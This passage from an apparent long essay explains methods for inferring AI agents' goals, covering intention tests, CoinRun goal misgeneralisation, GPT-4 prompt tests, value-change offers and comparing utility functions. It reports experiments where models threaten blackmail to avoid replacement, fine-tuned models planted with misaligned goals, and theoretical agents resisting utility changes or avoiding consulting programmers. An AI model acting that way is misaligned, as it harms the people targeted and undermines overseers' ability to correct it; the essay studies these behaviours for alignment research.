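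An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to its utility. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a mechanised causal graph by giving each of these three variables a mechanism variable, which sets how the original variable depends on whatever comes before it. These are the mouse's decision rule for the choice, p for the position and q for the utility. To find the graph's arrows, an experimenter changes one variable, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether that one responds. Here, changing either p or q alters the decision rule, so an arrow leads from each of them to the rule.

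The method can also separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese on nine trials out of ten, wherever the mouse ends up. If it still responds to changes in the ice, it cares about its position itself, but if it stops responding, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter also has to check that the response disappears when the mouse's choice has no effects. Otherwise the ice might be changing its behaviour in another way, perhaps by making it cold.

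Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the utilities they serve, given five assumptions. These include that the agent chooses optimally after every change and always breaks ties the same way, and that the experimenter can set the mechanisms however she likes. The result also depends on which variables she includes. If she records the courier's jolts but not the broken parcels, she'll conclude that the courier values a smooth ride for its own sake.

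The method can reveal influence that designers meant to prevent. Researchers had proposed training a recommender system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change users' opinions. But developers would often fit such a model to past clicks, so if people started reacting differently to recommended content, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this adaptation as a sign that the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

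### Known and unknown changes

The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about. If the cheese moves to the left permanently, the mouse can learn this over repeated trials. If the experimenter secretly moves it for a single trial, the mouse will still go right, but that isn't evidence that it doesn't want cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that come before an agent settles on its policy from changes that come after.

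This matters for artificial agents, because developers usually train a policy and then freeze it. Suppose a program learns to play the mouse with the cheese mostly on the right, and its developers move the cheese after freezing the policy. If the program can't see the cheese, it will keep choosing right however often it fails. The frozen policy fails the test, but the training process passes, because it would have produced a policy that chose left if the cheese had mostly been on the left. Kenton and colleagues compare this to a thermostat, which won't adapt if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

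An investigator who retrains a system in altered conditions is testing the training process. A frozen policy can still respond differently to different inputs, but to test it, she has to make the change visible to it, for example in the image on its screen or in the text of a prompt. If its behavior doesn't change, it may be indifferent to the outcome, or it may never have learned what the change implies.

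### Which outcomes an agent intends

An action usually has many effects, and an agent may have wanted only some of them. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give an example in which Louis plants a bomb at a table where Sibella is having lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. If Louis gains nothing from Sibella's death, he would still plant the bomb if it couldn't affect her, but not if it couldn't affect Rufus. In that case, he intends to kill only Rufus.

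Now suppose Louis gains 50 from each death. If Rufus is going to die anyway, Louis gets 50 by doing nothing and 100 by planting the bomb (leaving aside the risk of jail), so he still plants it. The same holds if Sibella is going to die anyway. Testing the deaths one at a time would therefore suggest that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for a minimal set of outcomes that, if all were fixed in advance, would remove his reason to act. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intended to affect both.

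The answer depends on the alternatives. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He values the money at 5 and impressing her at 3, and working costs him 1, so the job is worth 7. If the alternative is no job, worth 0, removing his reason for taking this one requires changing both the money and her admiration, so he intends both. If the alternative is another job with the same pay that would please his parents, which he values at 2, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

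What counts as intended also depends on which variables the model uses. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person counts as intending the collision but not the death. If it has one variable for both, the person counts as intending the death.

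These examples concern whether an agent intended to affect something. For an agent to have intended a particular result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that the result be possible and at least as good for the agent as any other possible result. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues show that this gives the wrong answer when luck can produce a better result than the agent can. Suppose a recommender system wants people to watch, and its best outcome is for a user to fall asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, not when its recommendations keep them watching.

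### The repaired definition

Ward and colleagues solve this by considering outcomes in particular settings, where a setting fixes everything that chance decides. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y in a set of settings W if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y guaranteed in W]

and no smaller choice of Y or W would satisfy this. E[U | π] is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy. On the right, the agent follows the alternative, but in the settings W the outcomes Y turn out as they would have under π. If the alternative is then at least as good, those outcomes were the agent's reason for preferring π.

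For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose he values the payout at 10 and the garage at 6, and doesn't care about the car. The fire gives him 10 − 6 = 4, and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. If he were going to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, so he wouldn't set the fire. He therefore intended to get the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, so he would still set the fire. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

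Because W must be minimal, it leaves out settings where the user would have fallen asleep anyway, since guaranteeing that the user watches makes no difference there. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't influence. Similarly, if a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over.

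Intended outcomes include means as well as ends. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone had already brought them. To find out whether the robot also values beans for their own sake, an investigator would need a test like the one that separates the mouse's position from the cheese.

### From behaviour to intention

An investigator usually can't check this condition directly, because it refers to the agent's utilities and beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. Let Γ(M) be the policy that an agent adopts in situation M, and let M′ be the same situation with the outcomes Y guaranteed in the settings W. The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes if

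Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′)

and, again, Y and W contain nothing superfluous. An investigator can check whether the policy changes without knowing what the agent values.

They prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions:

1. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility after every intervention.
2. The agent adopts π instead of the alternative only if π is strictly better, so it chooses the alternative if there is a tie.

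To see why, suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ once the outcomes are certain. Guaranteeing what π would have produced anyway doesn't change the value of π. An optimal agent wouldn't switch to something worse, so π̂ must be at least as good as π, which is the condition for intention. Conversely, suppose π̂ is at least as good as π once the outcomes are certain. If π̂ is better, an optimal agent switches to it. If the two are equally good, the agent switches because of the second assumption.

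No real agent satisfies the first assumption exactly, because it would have to know about every change and understand all the consequences. An agent confused by a change may act differently and appear to have intended something it didn't. The courier takes the worse route on a fifth of its runs, which also violates the assumption, so an investigator has to compare how often it takes each route before and after the change.

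Habit can violate the second assumption. A commuter who leaves home at seven to be at work on time may keep doing so after her office stops checking, because leaving then is no trouble. An investigator would wrongly conclude that she had never left early to be on time. To avoid this, the investigator can make the action being tested slightly inconvenient. The courier's careful route is already inconvenient because it takes longer.

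### Moving the coin

Researchers know which reward function they used to train a reinforcement learner and can check whether the trained agent pursues the same thing. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. By default the coin is at the right end, so an agent that wants the coin and one that just wants to go right behave alike.

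Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels of this kind and then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, and it avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

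The agent still got many coins. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about preventing this failure, a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward, so it was probably running into coins by accident.

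Collecting a coin is therefore weak evidence that the agent wants coins. Suppose an agent that wanted coins would collect 90% of them, compared with the standard agent's 59%. Each coin collected would then favour the hypothesis that the agent wants coins by 0.90/0.59, or about 1.5 to 1, while each coin missed would count against it by about 4 to 1.

Varying the coin's position during training changed the result. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at a random position in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere in the level.

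Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to both kinds of agent. The agent trained with fixed coins keeps heading for the end of the level when the experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, so they conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. This shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own, because they didn't test every combination of outcomes. The agent trained with varied positions no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. But a coin directly in the agent's path is a poor test, because in Langosco and colleagues' version of the game reaching the coin ends the episode, whatever the agent wanted. A detour to get the coin would be better evidence.

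The agent that ignored coins might have been trying to go right or trying to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no clear difference to them. An investigator relying on those estimates would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

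In other games, agents kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When they reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Shah and colleagues found similar behavior in an agent that collected apples and used shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields in longer episodes even when no monsters were left. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved correctly.

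An agent can also fail because the change has disabled it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but this failure is not evidence about its goal. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the new behaviour is for an agent pursuing some reward and for a system following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing some reward, and 0.07 for an agent that had only memorised a route and got lost.

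### Guaranteeing outcomes in a prompt

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Its weights were frozen, but it could respond to changes in the prompt. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

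In another demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept trying. The apple was a control, showing that mentioning just any fruit wouldn't change the model's behaviour.

The test seems to give the wrong answer in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Because GPT-4 behaved differently when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the behavioural definition implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

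Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach him, just as the driver didn't intend to kill his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they think it may have intended to teach him.

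In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. An investigator could test whether the explosive's name or the user's knowledge caused the refusal by having the user name the explosive but say that he doesn't know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the cause would be the name. The ambulance case needs a similar control, since an ambulance on its way may also suggest that a professional has already assessed the user. These demonstrations used only a few prompts, and an investigator would need to repeat each version many times to distinguish a change of policy from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

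### Removing a stated reason

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can also remove a stated reason and see whether the decision changes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to save themselves. Some models wrote sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

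The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For every sentence, they had the model rewrite the reasoning from that point 100 times and compared the outcomes with and without the sentence. They sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. Models often repeat a deleted idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the remaining text.

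Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly affected the outcome. The researchers measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, and found values of about 0.001 to 0.003. At 0.003, no outcome's probability can have changed by more than about four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

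Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were more like rationalisations than causes. Their result is good evidence about the statements but weaker evidence about the goal, since a model may act to preserve itself without writing that down. Another of their experiments shows that a hint can gradually bias a model's reasoning without appearing in it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and chose 40 examples of reasoning in which it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. When they copied part of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model became more likely to give the wrong answer, and the effect grew as they copied more.

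To test whether a model blackmails someone in order to survive, an investigator should guarantee its survival in the scenario. If the model then stops blackmailing, survival was probably part of its reason. If it continues, survival may still have been one of several reasons, each enough on its own to motivate the blackmail.

### Side effects and disbelief

Many interventions change more than one thing, as the sentence about C-4 did. Foam protects the courier's parcels but also makes them heavier, and a robot that avoids cobbles with light loads may take them with heavy ones. An investigator can check this by adding the same weight without the protection. If the robot switches to the fast route only when the parcels have foam, the weight wasn't the cause. This method can rule out only the side effects she thinks to test.

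The agent may also not believe that anything has changed. Suppose the robot thinks there is only a 10% chance that the foam works. It then expects the careful route to be needed to protect the parcel in 90% of cases, so the route's advantage is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, compared with 1 without foam. The robot will take it on about 75% of runs instead of 80%. That difference would be too small to notice in ten runs, and an investigator who assumed that the robot trusted the foam would conclude that it didn't care about its parcels. She could first let it make some deliveries with foam and learn that the parcels survive.

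With language models, the wording of an intervention can make it less effective. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical objections, into models' reasoning. Sentences the researchers wrote had little effect on the outcome, and in 24.5% of cases they didn't affect the next part of the reasoning. When the researchers instead used sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point, the share that didn't affect the next part of the reasoning fell to 11.4%, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. An investigator who had tried only handwritten sentences would have underestimated how much such considerations could influence the model.

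A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it would if it thought the situation was real.

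## Behaviour under an altered utility function

Packing the parcels in foam changes the courier's situation but not its utility function. An investigator can also keep the situation fixed and ask what the agent would do if it valued something else. She can calculate this from an estimated utility function or, if she has access to the agent's internals, install a different utility function and observe its behaviour. She can also offer the agent the change and see whether it accepts.

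### Changing one term on paper

The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), a study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or replace it, at an average cost of about $8,000. A worn engine costs more to run and is more likely to break down with passengers on board. Engineers normally use the costs to calculate the best replacement policy. Rust instead used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to infer the costs as Zurcher saw them.

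Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, R the cost of replacing the engine, and c(x) the monthly running cost, including whatever Zurcher thinks breakdowns cost in lost goodwill. Keeping the engine this month has a utility of −c(x), and replacing it has a utility of −R − c(0). Mileage can't be all that matters, because Zurcher replaced engines at anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust therefore gave each option a hidden term for things that Zurcher knew and the records left out. With the usual assumptions about the hidden terms, this gives the noisy choice rule with an addition for the future:

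log-odds of replacing = c(x) − c(0) − R + γ × (W(0) − W(x))

W(x) is the utility Zurcher can expect from next month on if the engine now has mileage x, so the last term is the later benefit of a fresh engine.

Rust's algorithm has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop solves for W using a guess at the costs. The outer loop calculates how probable the recorded decisions are under that guess, then adjusts the guess to make them more probable. After this search has finished, an altered-utility test needs only one more run of the inner loop. The investigator changes R, solves for W again and calculates the new probabilities of each decision.

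econirl's *Counterfactuals*, a documentation page for software that fits such models, works through a case. Raising the replacement cost from 3.07 to 4.00 units of utility lowers the probability of replacement at one level of wear from 8.6% to 5.5%.

Solving again for W after changing R affects the predicted probability. If the investigator raised R by 0.93 but kept the old values of W, the log-odds would fall by 0.93 and the probability would drop to 3.6%. With the new values, the log-odds fall by only 0.48, because a worn engine will need replacing soon anyway and a manager who puts it off will soon have to pay the higher price.

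Re-solving the model also differs from comparing buses that happen to have different replacement costs, because it changes R while holding running costs fixed. New engines for Madison's newer buses cost about 25% more than for one of its older models, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. A higher price alone should have led him to replace them later, and Rust presumes that the newer buses' running costs rose faster.

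An investigator can alter only the terms she has estimated separately. Rust had no records of breakdowns or of monthly maintenance spending, so he could estimate only the combined cost of maintenance, fuel, insurance and lost goodwill. His estimates therefore can't show how Zurcher would have run the garage if he hadn't cared about stranded passengers.

### Why a good fit can give a bad prediction

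If the price of engines actually rises, the investigator can compare her prediction with what the manager does. A model that fitted the old records perfectly may still predict the manager's response incorrectly.

If the manager in the software example gives no thought to the future (γ = 0), the investigator can pick a steeper running-cost curve that yields the same replacement probability at every mileage as before. The replacement cost R is 3.07 under both explanations, because replacing an engine with no miles on it brings no benefit, so the log-odds of doing so are −R. But after the price rise, the predicted replacement probability falls to 5.5% for the far-sighted manager and to 3.6% for the short-sighted one.

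To tell them apart, she needs a lot of data from after the rise. If 55 of 1,000 decisions at that level of wear are replacements, the likelihood ratio favours the far-sighted manager by about 90 to 1. With a tenth as many decisions and the same proportion of replacements, the ratio would be only 1.6 to 1.

According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice probabilities alone can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs unless the investigator restricts the agent's preferences. Rust tested whether Zurcher was short-sighted, and *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* repeated Rust's six main tests and got essentially the same p-values. Rust's results are therefore unlikely to come from data-processing errors, but the tests still depend on the shape he assumed for the cost curve.

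Economists often fill such gaps by setting one part of the payoff to zero. This is harmless for some predictions, but *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that it introduces important biases when the altered case has a different discount factor or different rules for how the situation evolves, such as engines that wear out more slowly. The assumed distribution of the hidden terms causes a similar problem. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that this distribution is used both to fit the model and to re-solve it. Rust also assumed that the hidden terms carry over from one month to the next only through mileage, which would be false if Zurcher knew about a slow oil leak.

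A real manager may also have options that the model lacks. Zurcher used older buses for charter work and low-mileage routes, and Rust notes that using a bus less is an obvious substitute for maintaining it more. If engines became more expensive, Zurcher could reassign buses, which a model with only "keep" and "replace" doesn't include. He might also wait if he thought the price rise was temporary, and replacements would then fall by more than the model predicts.

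The method is accurate when none of these problems occurs. The econirl page reports a simulation with 200 levels of engine wear, in which the researcher knows the true parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the distance between two policies, changing one reward parameter moved the true policy by 0.083, and the fitted model's prediction was off by 0.006. Slowing the engines' wear moved the true policy by 0.045, with an error of 0.007. Because the simulated manager satisfies every assumption of the model, these results show that the estimation works but don't test the assumptions.

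### Installing a utility function

Researchers can give an artificial agent a known utility function and check whether their method recovers it. They can't check an estimate of Zurcher's utilities this way, because nobody knows his true utilities.

Training an agent on a known reward isn't enough to ensure that it values that reward, as the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin showed. If an IRL method returned "go right" for such an agent, a researcher who compared it with the training reward would mark a correct answer as wrong. She needs to confirm that the agent has the intended values, preferably without relying on the method she is testing.

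Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, came close to this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They asked it to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with one letter. Because the model is open, they could read the score it gives each letter before answering. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the choice, so they didn't have to estimate the odds from repeated answers.

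They described the model's preferences with the formula

utility = μ − ρ × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and ρ measures risk aversion. (The paper writes β for ρ, which here stands for the rationality parameter.) At ρ = 0, only the expected return counts.

To install a value of ρ, the researchers calculated the utility difference for each pair of portfolios, multiplied it by a chosen β, and adjusted the model's weights until the gap between its scores for the two portfolios matched this product. They also penalised shortcuts, such as favouring whichever portfolio came first. Then they estimated ρ from pairs the model hadn't seen in training.

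Suppose the safer portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the riskier one returns 14% with a standard deviation of 40%. An agent is indifferent between them at ρ = 4/1,596, or about 0.0025. The table's last column gives the share of choices the fitted formula implies for this pair.

| Version of the model | Installed ρ | Estimated ρ | Estimated β | Implied share choosing the riskier portfolio |
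|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | – | 0.0091 | 0.04 | 40% |
| Nearly risk-neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.00 | 98% |
| Risk-averse | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.72 | 9% |

The original model has the highest ρ of the three but would still take the riskier portfolio 40% of the time, because its β is so low that it chooses almost at random. An investigator who looked only at how often each version took the risk would have ranked their ρ values in the wrong order.

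The estimates miss the installed values by about 4 and 3.5 standard errors, more than the standard errors can explain. But the misses are tiny in practice, since neither changes the utility difference between this pair of portfolios by as much as 0.1. Installing two values also made the test stronger, because a faulty method that returned 0.0045 for every model would have passed a test with only one. In another check with the nearly risk-neutral version, Buchanan and Foster installed β values of 1, 2 and 4 and recovered 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991.

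This is still an easy test, because the researchers trained the model to obey the same formula that they later fitted to it. The result shows that the training carried over to new numbers and that the estimator can find a utility function whose shape it already assumes. A harder test would train the model on a utility function with a different shape, such as one that penalises only returns below 5%, and give the model to investigators who don't know which function was used. A good method should either find the new shape or show clearly that the old one doesn't fit.

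An agent can also have a defect that a precise estimate of ρ does not reveal. In an earlier nearly risk-neutral version, trained without most of the penalties, the estimate of ρ was again about 0.0001 and the formula explained 99.97% of the variation in the scores. But when the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, the odds between the original two changed. On an index where 1 means no change, this version scored 0.355, which corresponds to the odds shifting by a factor of 4.6. The final version scored 0.948, which corresponds to a shift of about 11%.

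Buchanan and Foster tried other wordings only on models they hadn't retrained. For the original Llama model, putting the same portfolios in a compact list lowered the estimate of ρ from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Letting the model reason before it answered lowered the estimate to 0.0050. The preferences installed by retraining might change less with wording than the original model's did, or they might hold only for the wording used in training. An investigator could find out by repeating the estimate on the retrained models with the compact list.

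### Installed goals that don't hold together

Researchers also plant goals less directly, by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) and letting it pick up the goal from the examples. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) examined models that other researchers had made this way to study misbehaviour, along with some of their own. One set of examples consisted of answers containing insecure computer code, another of answers that exploited a stated metric instead of doing the task, and a third of harmless personal details that together fit Adolf Hitler.

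They put 175 short questions to each model 20 times. A coherent model can vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it doesn't care which answer it gives, so they chose clear questions with high stakes or an obvious right answer. A second language model then sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the effective number of positions is

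exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

The value is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. One dissenting answer out of 20 gives 1.22.

Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Fine-tuning on narrow examples multiplied this number by between 1.1 and 2.3 (an increase of 0.10 to 0.85 in its average logarithm). When asked "Who are you? Describe yourself", GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

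The model trained on Hitler's biography shows why this matters for planted goals. When asked who it was, it often answered as Hitler, and earlier researchers had described it as having adopted his persona. But it was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" An agent that believed it was Hitler wouldn't think the user was Hitler too. The training seems to have made the model bring up Hitler in many contexts, which is a simpler explanation than a persona with its own aims.

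An investigator may fail to recover a goal from such a model because it has no stable goal, even if her method is sound. Counting how often the model misbehaves won't show whether it has one, because a model that weakly pursues a bad goal can misbehave as often as a model that switches between incompatible characters. She should therefore check that the model's answers are compatible with each other before she uses it to test a method.

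Some models were also less capable after fine-tuning. The two least coherent, trained on insecure code and on exploiting metrics, lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test, so part of their inconsistency may be due to general damage. Graham and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding reasoning to the training examples helped but left the models well short of ordinary ones. Changing the tone of the examples made no discernible difference. Mixing in ordinary training data brought two models with a planted political slant on economics back to normal, though the researchers ran only a few trials.

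Both retrained portfolio models kept to the permitted answers and treated identical portfolios alike more reliably than the original did, probably because their training penalised both kinds of failure. But in the risk-averse model, adding a worse third portfolio shifted the odds between the other two more than it did in the original (index scores of 0.800 and 0.920 respectively), and choices formed cycles slightly more often. The 175 questions would be a reasonable way to test whether the retrained models stayed coherent on other subjects.

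### Offering the agent a change

Suppose an agent maximises u and expects to produce 10 units of u if nobody interferes with it. If someone replaces u with v, it will go on to pursue v, and it expects that only 7 units of u will result. The agent judges both futures by u, because that is the utility function it has when it decides. It should therefore pay up to 3 units to stay as it is. In general, the most it should pay is

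E[u | no change] − E[u | change]

The price an agent would demand for accepting a new utility function can be negative. A negotiator who wants only money might welcome becoming someone who cares about fairness if she thought people would then offer her better deals. If she expected to earn 12 after the change instead of 10, she should be willing to pay up to 2 for it. Her willingness to change would not be evidence that she already valued fairness.

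Resistance to a change in utility function also has more than one possible explanation. For the courier that values intact parcels, a careful run without foam has a utility of 1 (2 for the parcel minus 1 for the time), and a fast run has a utility of 0. With its present utility function, the courier goes carefully on 80% of runs and averages 0.8 per run. With the speed utility function, it would go carefully on only 20% and average 0.2 by its present utilities. Over 100 runs the difference is 60 units, so the courier should give up as much as that to avoid the change.

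If that's why the robot resists, it should stop resisting once there is foam. With foam, a careful run is worth 1 and a fast run 2, so the robot takes the fast route on 80% of runs whether or not anyone changes its utilities, and averages 1.8 either way. A robot that still gave up 60 units to keep its utilities would have some other reason. It might not trust the foam, it might expect the change to affect other jobs, or it might value staying the same for its own sake.

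Acceptance is harder to interpret, since an agent that cares a great deal about u may still have reasons not to resist. An investigator can test some of them by varying the offer:

| Why the agent might accept | What to try |
|---|---|
| It would act in the same way with the new utilities | Offer a change that would make it act differently |
| Resisting costs more than the change would | Make resisting cheaper |
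| It doesn't believe that the change will happen | Let it see the same change made to another agent |
| Its designers made it indifferent to the change | Offer very different changes and see whether it ever pays |

An agent may also resist learning about its values when it is unsure what they should be. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that assigns a 50% probability to baking cakes being right and 50% to killing people being right. It can either bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, because the expected utility of doing so is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for baking a cake.

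If the agent asks what is right, it will do as it is told, producing one cake or three deaths with equal probability. If it judges these results by its present, divided values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. It doesn't ask, because causing the deaths without asking is worth 1.5. If it instead judges each result by the values it would hold after asking, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, so it asks.

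The second way of judging still fails if the agent can guess the answer. Suppose it is sure the programmers will say "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5. Armstrong proposes that such an agent should satisfy a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Under this rule, none of the agent's actions may change the probability it expects to give to each view, whatever facts it takes as given. An agent that knew the answer would be "cake" would already have to favour cake, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

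The example shows that an agent may refuse to ask its programmers even when it is unsure of its values. An agent that readily consults them may still not be open. Armstrong points out that a capable agent could ask leading questions, or choose whom to ask and when, to get the answer that suits its present values.

### Agents built to be indifferent

Armstrong also shows how to build an agent that has no reason to resist or seek a change. When the signal to switch from u to v arrives, the agent's utility function becomes

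v − E[v | the change happens] + E[u | the change fails]

plus a constant left over from any earlier changes. The design includes a tiny chance that something blocks the signal for good, so that "the change fails" refers to something that could really happen.

Suppose the agent expects 10 units of u if the change fails and 40 units of v if it succeeds. After the change its utility is v − 40 + 10, which it expects to equal 10. It expects the same without the change, so it won't give up any utility to prevent the change or bring it about. Once the change has happened, the 40 and the 10 are constants that don't affect which action is best, so the agent pursues v as single-mindedly as it had pursued u. It also gains nothing by making v easier to satisfy beforehand, because if it raised the expected 40 to 60, the formula would subtract 60.

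The ordinary maximiser's price of 3 units was evidence about u, but an indifferent agent's price is 0 whatever u and v are. Its response to the offer is therefore equally likely under every hypothesis about its utilities and doesn't favour any of them. The investigator has to rely on its other choices, which reflect u until the change.

Those choices can also reveal the indifference. Suppose the agent can do a job now for 5 units of u or wait until next week and do it for 6, and it knows that someone will replace u with v tomorrow. An ordinary maximiser of u does the job now, because by next week it will no longer be maximising u. The indifferent agent plans as if the change were going to fail, so it waits for the 6 units and then never does the job, because by next week it is maximising v.

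Armstrong's agent is indifferent only to changes made through the channel its designers provided, and it may resist any other attempt to change its values. It also has no particular reason to look after that channel. In an earlier version of the idea, about an off switch, he notes that an indifferent agent might take the switch apart if it needed the materials. That would look like resistance, but an investigator could check whether it was by offering the agent the same materials from somewhere else.

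## Measuring how far apart two utility functions are

How much an agent should give up to avoid getting a new utility function depends on how different it is from the old one. Investigators also need to measure this difference when they compare an estimated utility function with an installed one, or this year's estimate with last year's. The measure should be 0 when two functions represent the same preferences, even if they assign different numbers to the same outcomes.

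Subtracting one function's utilities from another's is not a reliable way to measure how much their preferences differ. Suppose three functions give three outcomes the utilities (0, 1, 2), (10, 30, 50) and (0, 2, 1). The second is 20 times the first plus 10, so it represents the same preferences over gambles. The third reverses the order of the first function's best two outcomes. But the straight-line distance from the first function to the second is about 57, and the distance to the third is about 1.4. The distance can also be small when the preferences are opposite, as with (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01, 0), which are less than 0.03 apart.

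An investigator can avoid both errors in three steps:

1. Subtract each function's average, which removes the arbitrary zero point. This gives (−1, 0, 1), (−20, 0, 20) and (−1, 1, 0).
2. Divide each function by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), which removes the arbitrary unit. The first two functions are now identical.
3. Multiply two functions outcome by outcome and add up the products. The result is their correlation ρ, and the Pearson distance between them is √((1 − ρ)/2).

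| Compared with (0, 1, 2) | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 30, 50) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |

After the first two steps, every utility function over three outcomes is a point on a circle, except for complete indifference, which is at the centre. The distance between two points depends only on the angle between them, which is 60 degrees for (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). The distance also reflects how much a difference matters. For example, (0, 99, 100) and (0, 100, 99) also differ on which outcome is best, but they are less than 0.01 apart.

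### Regret

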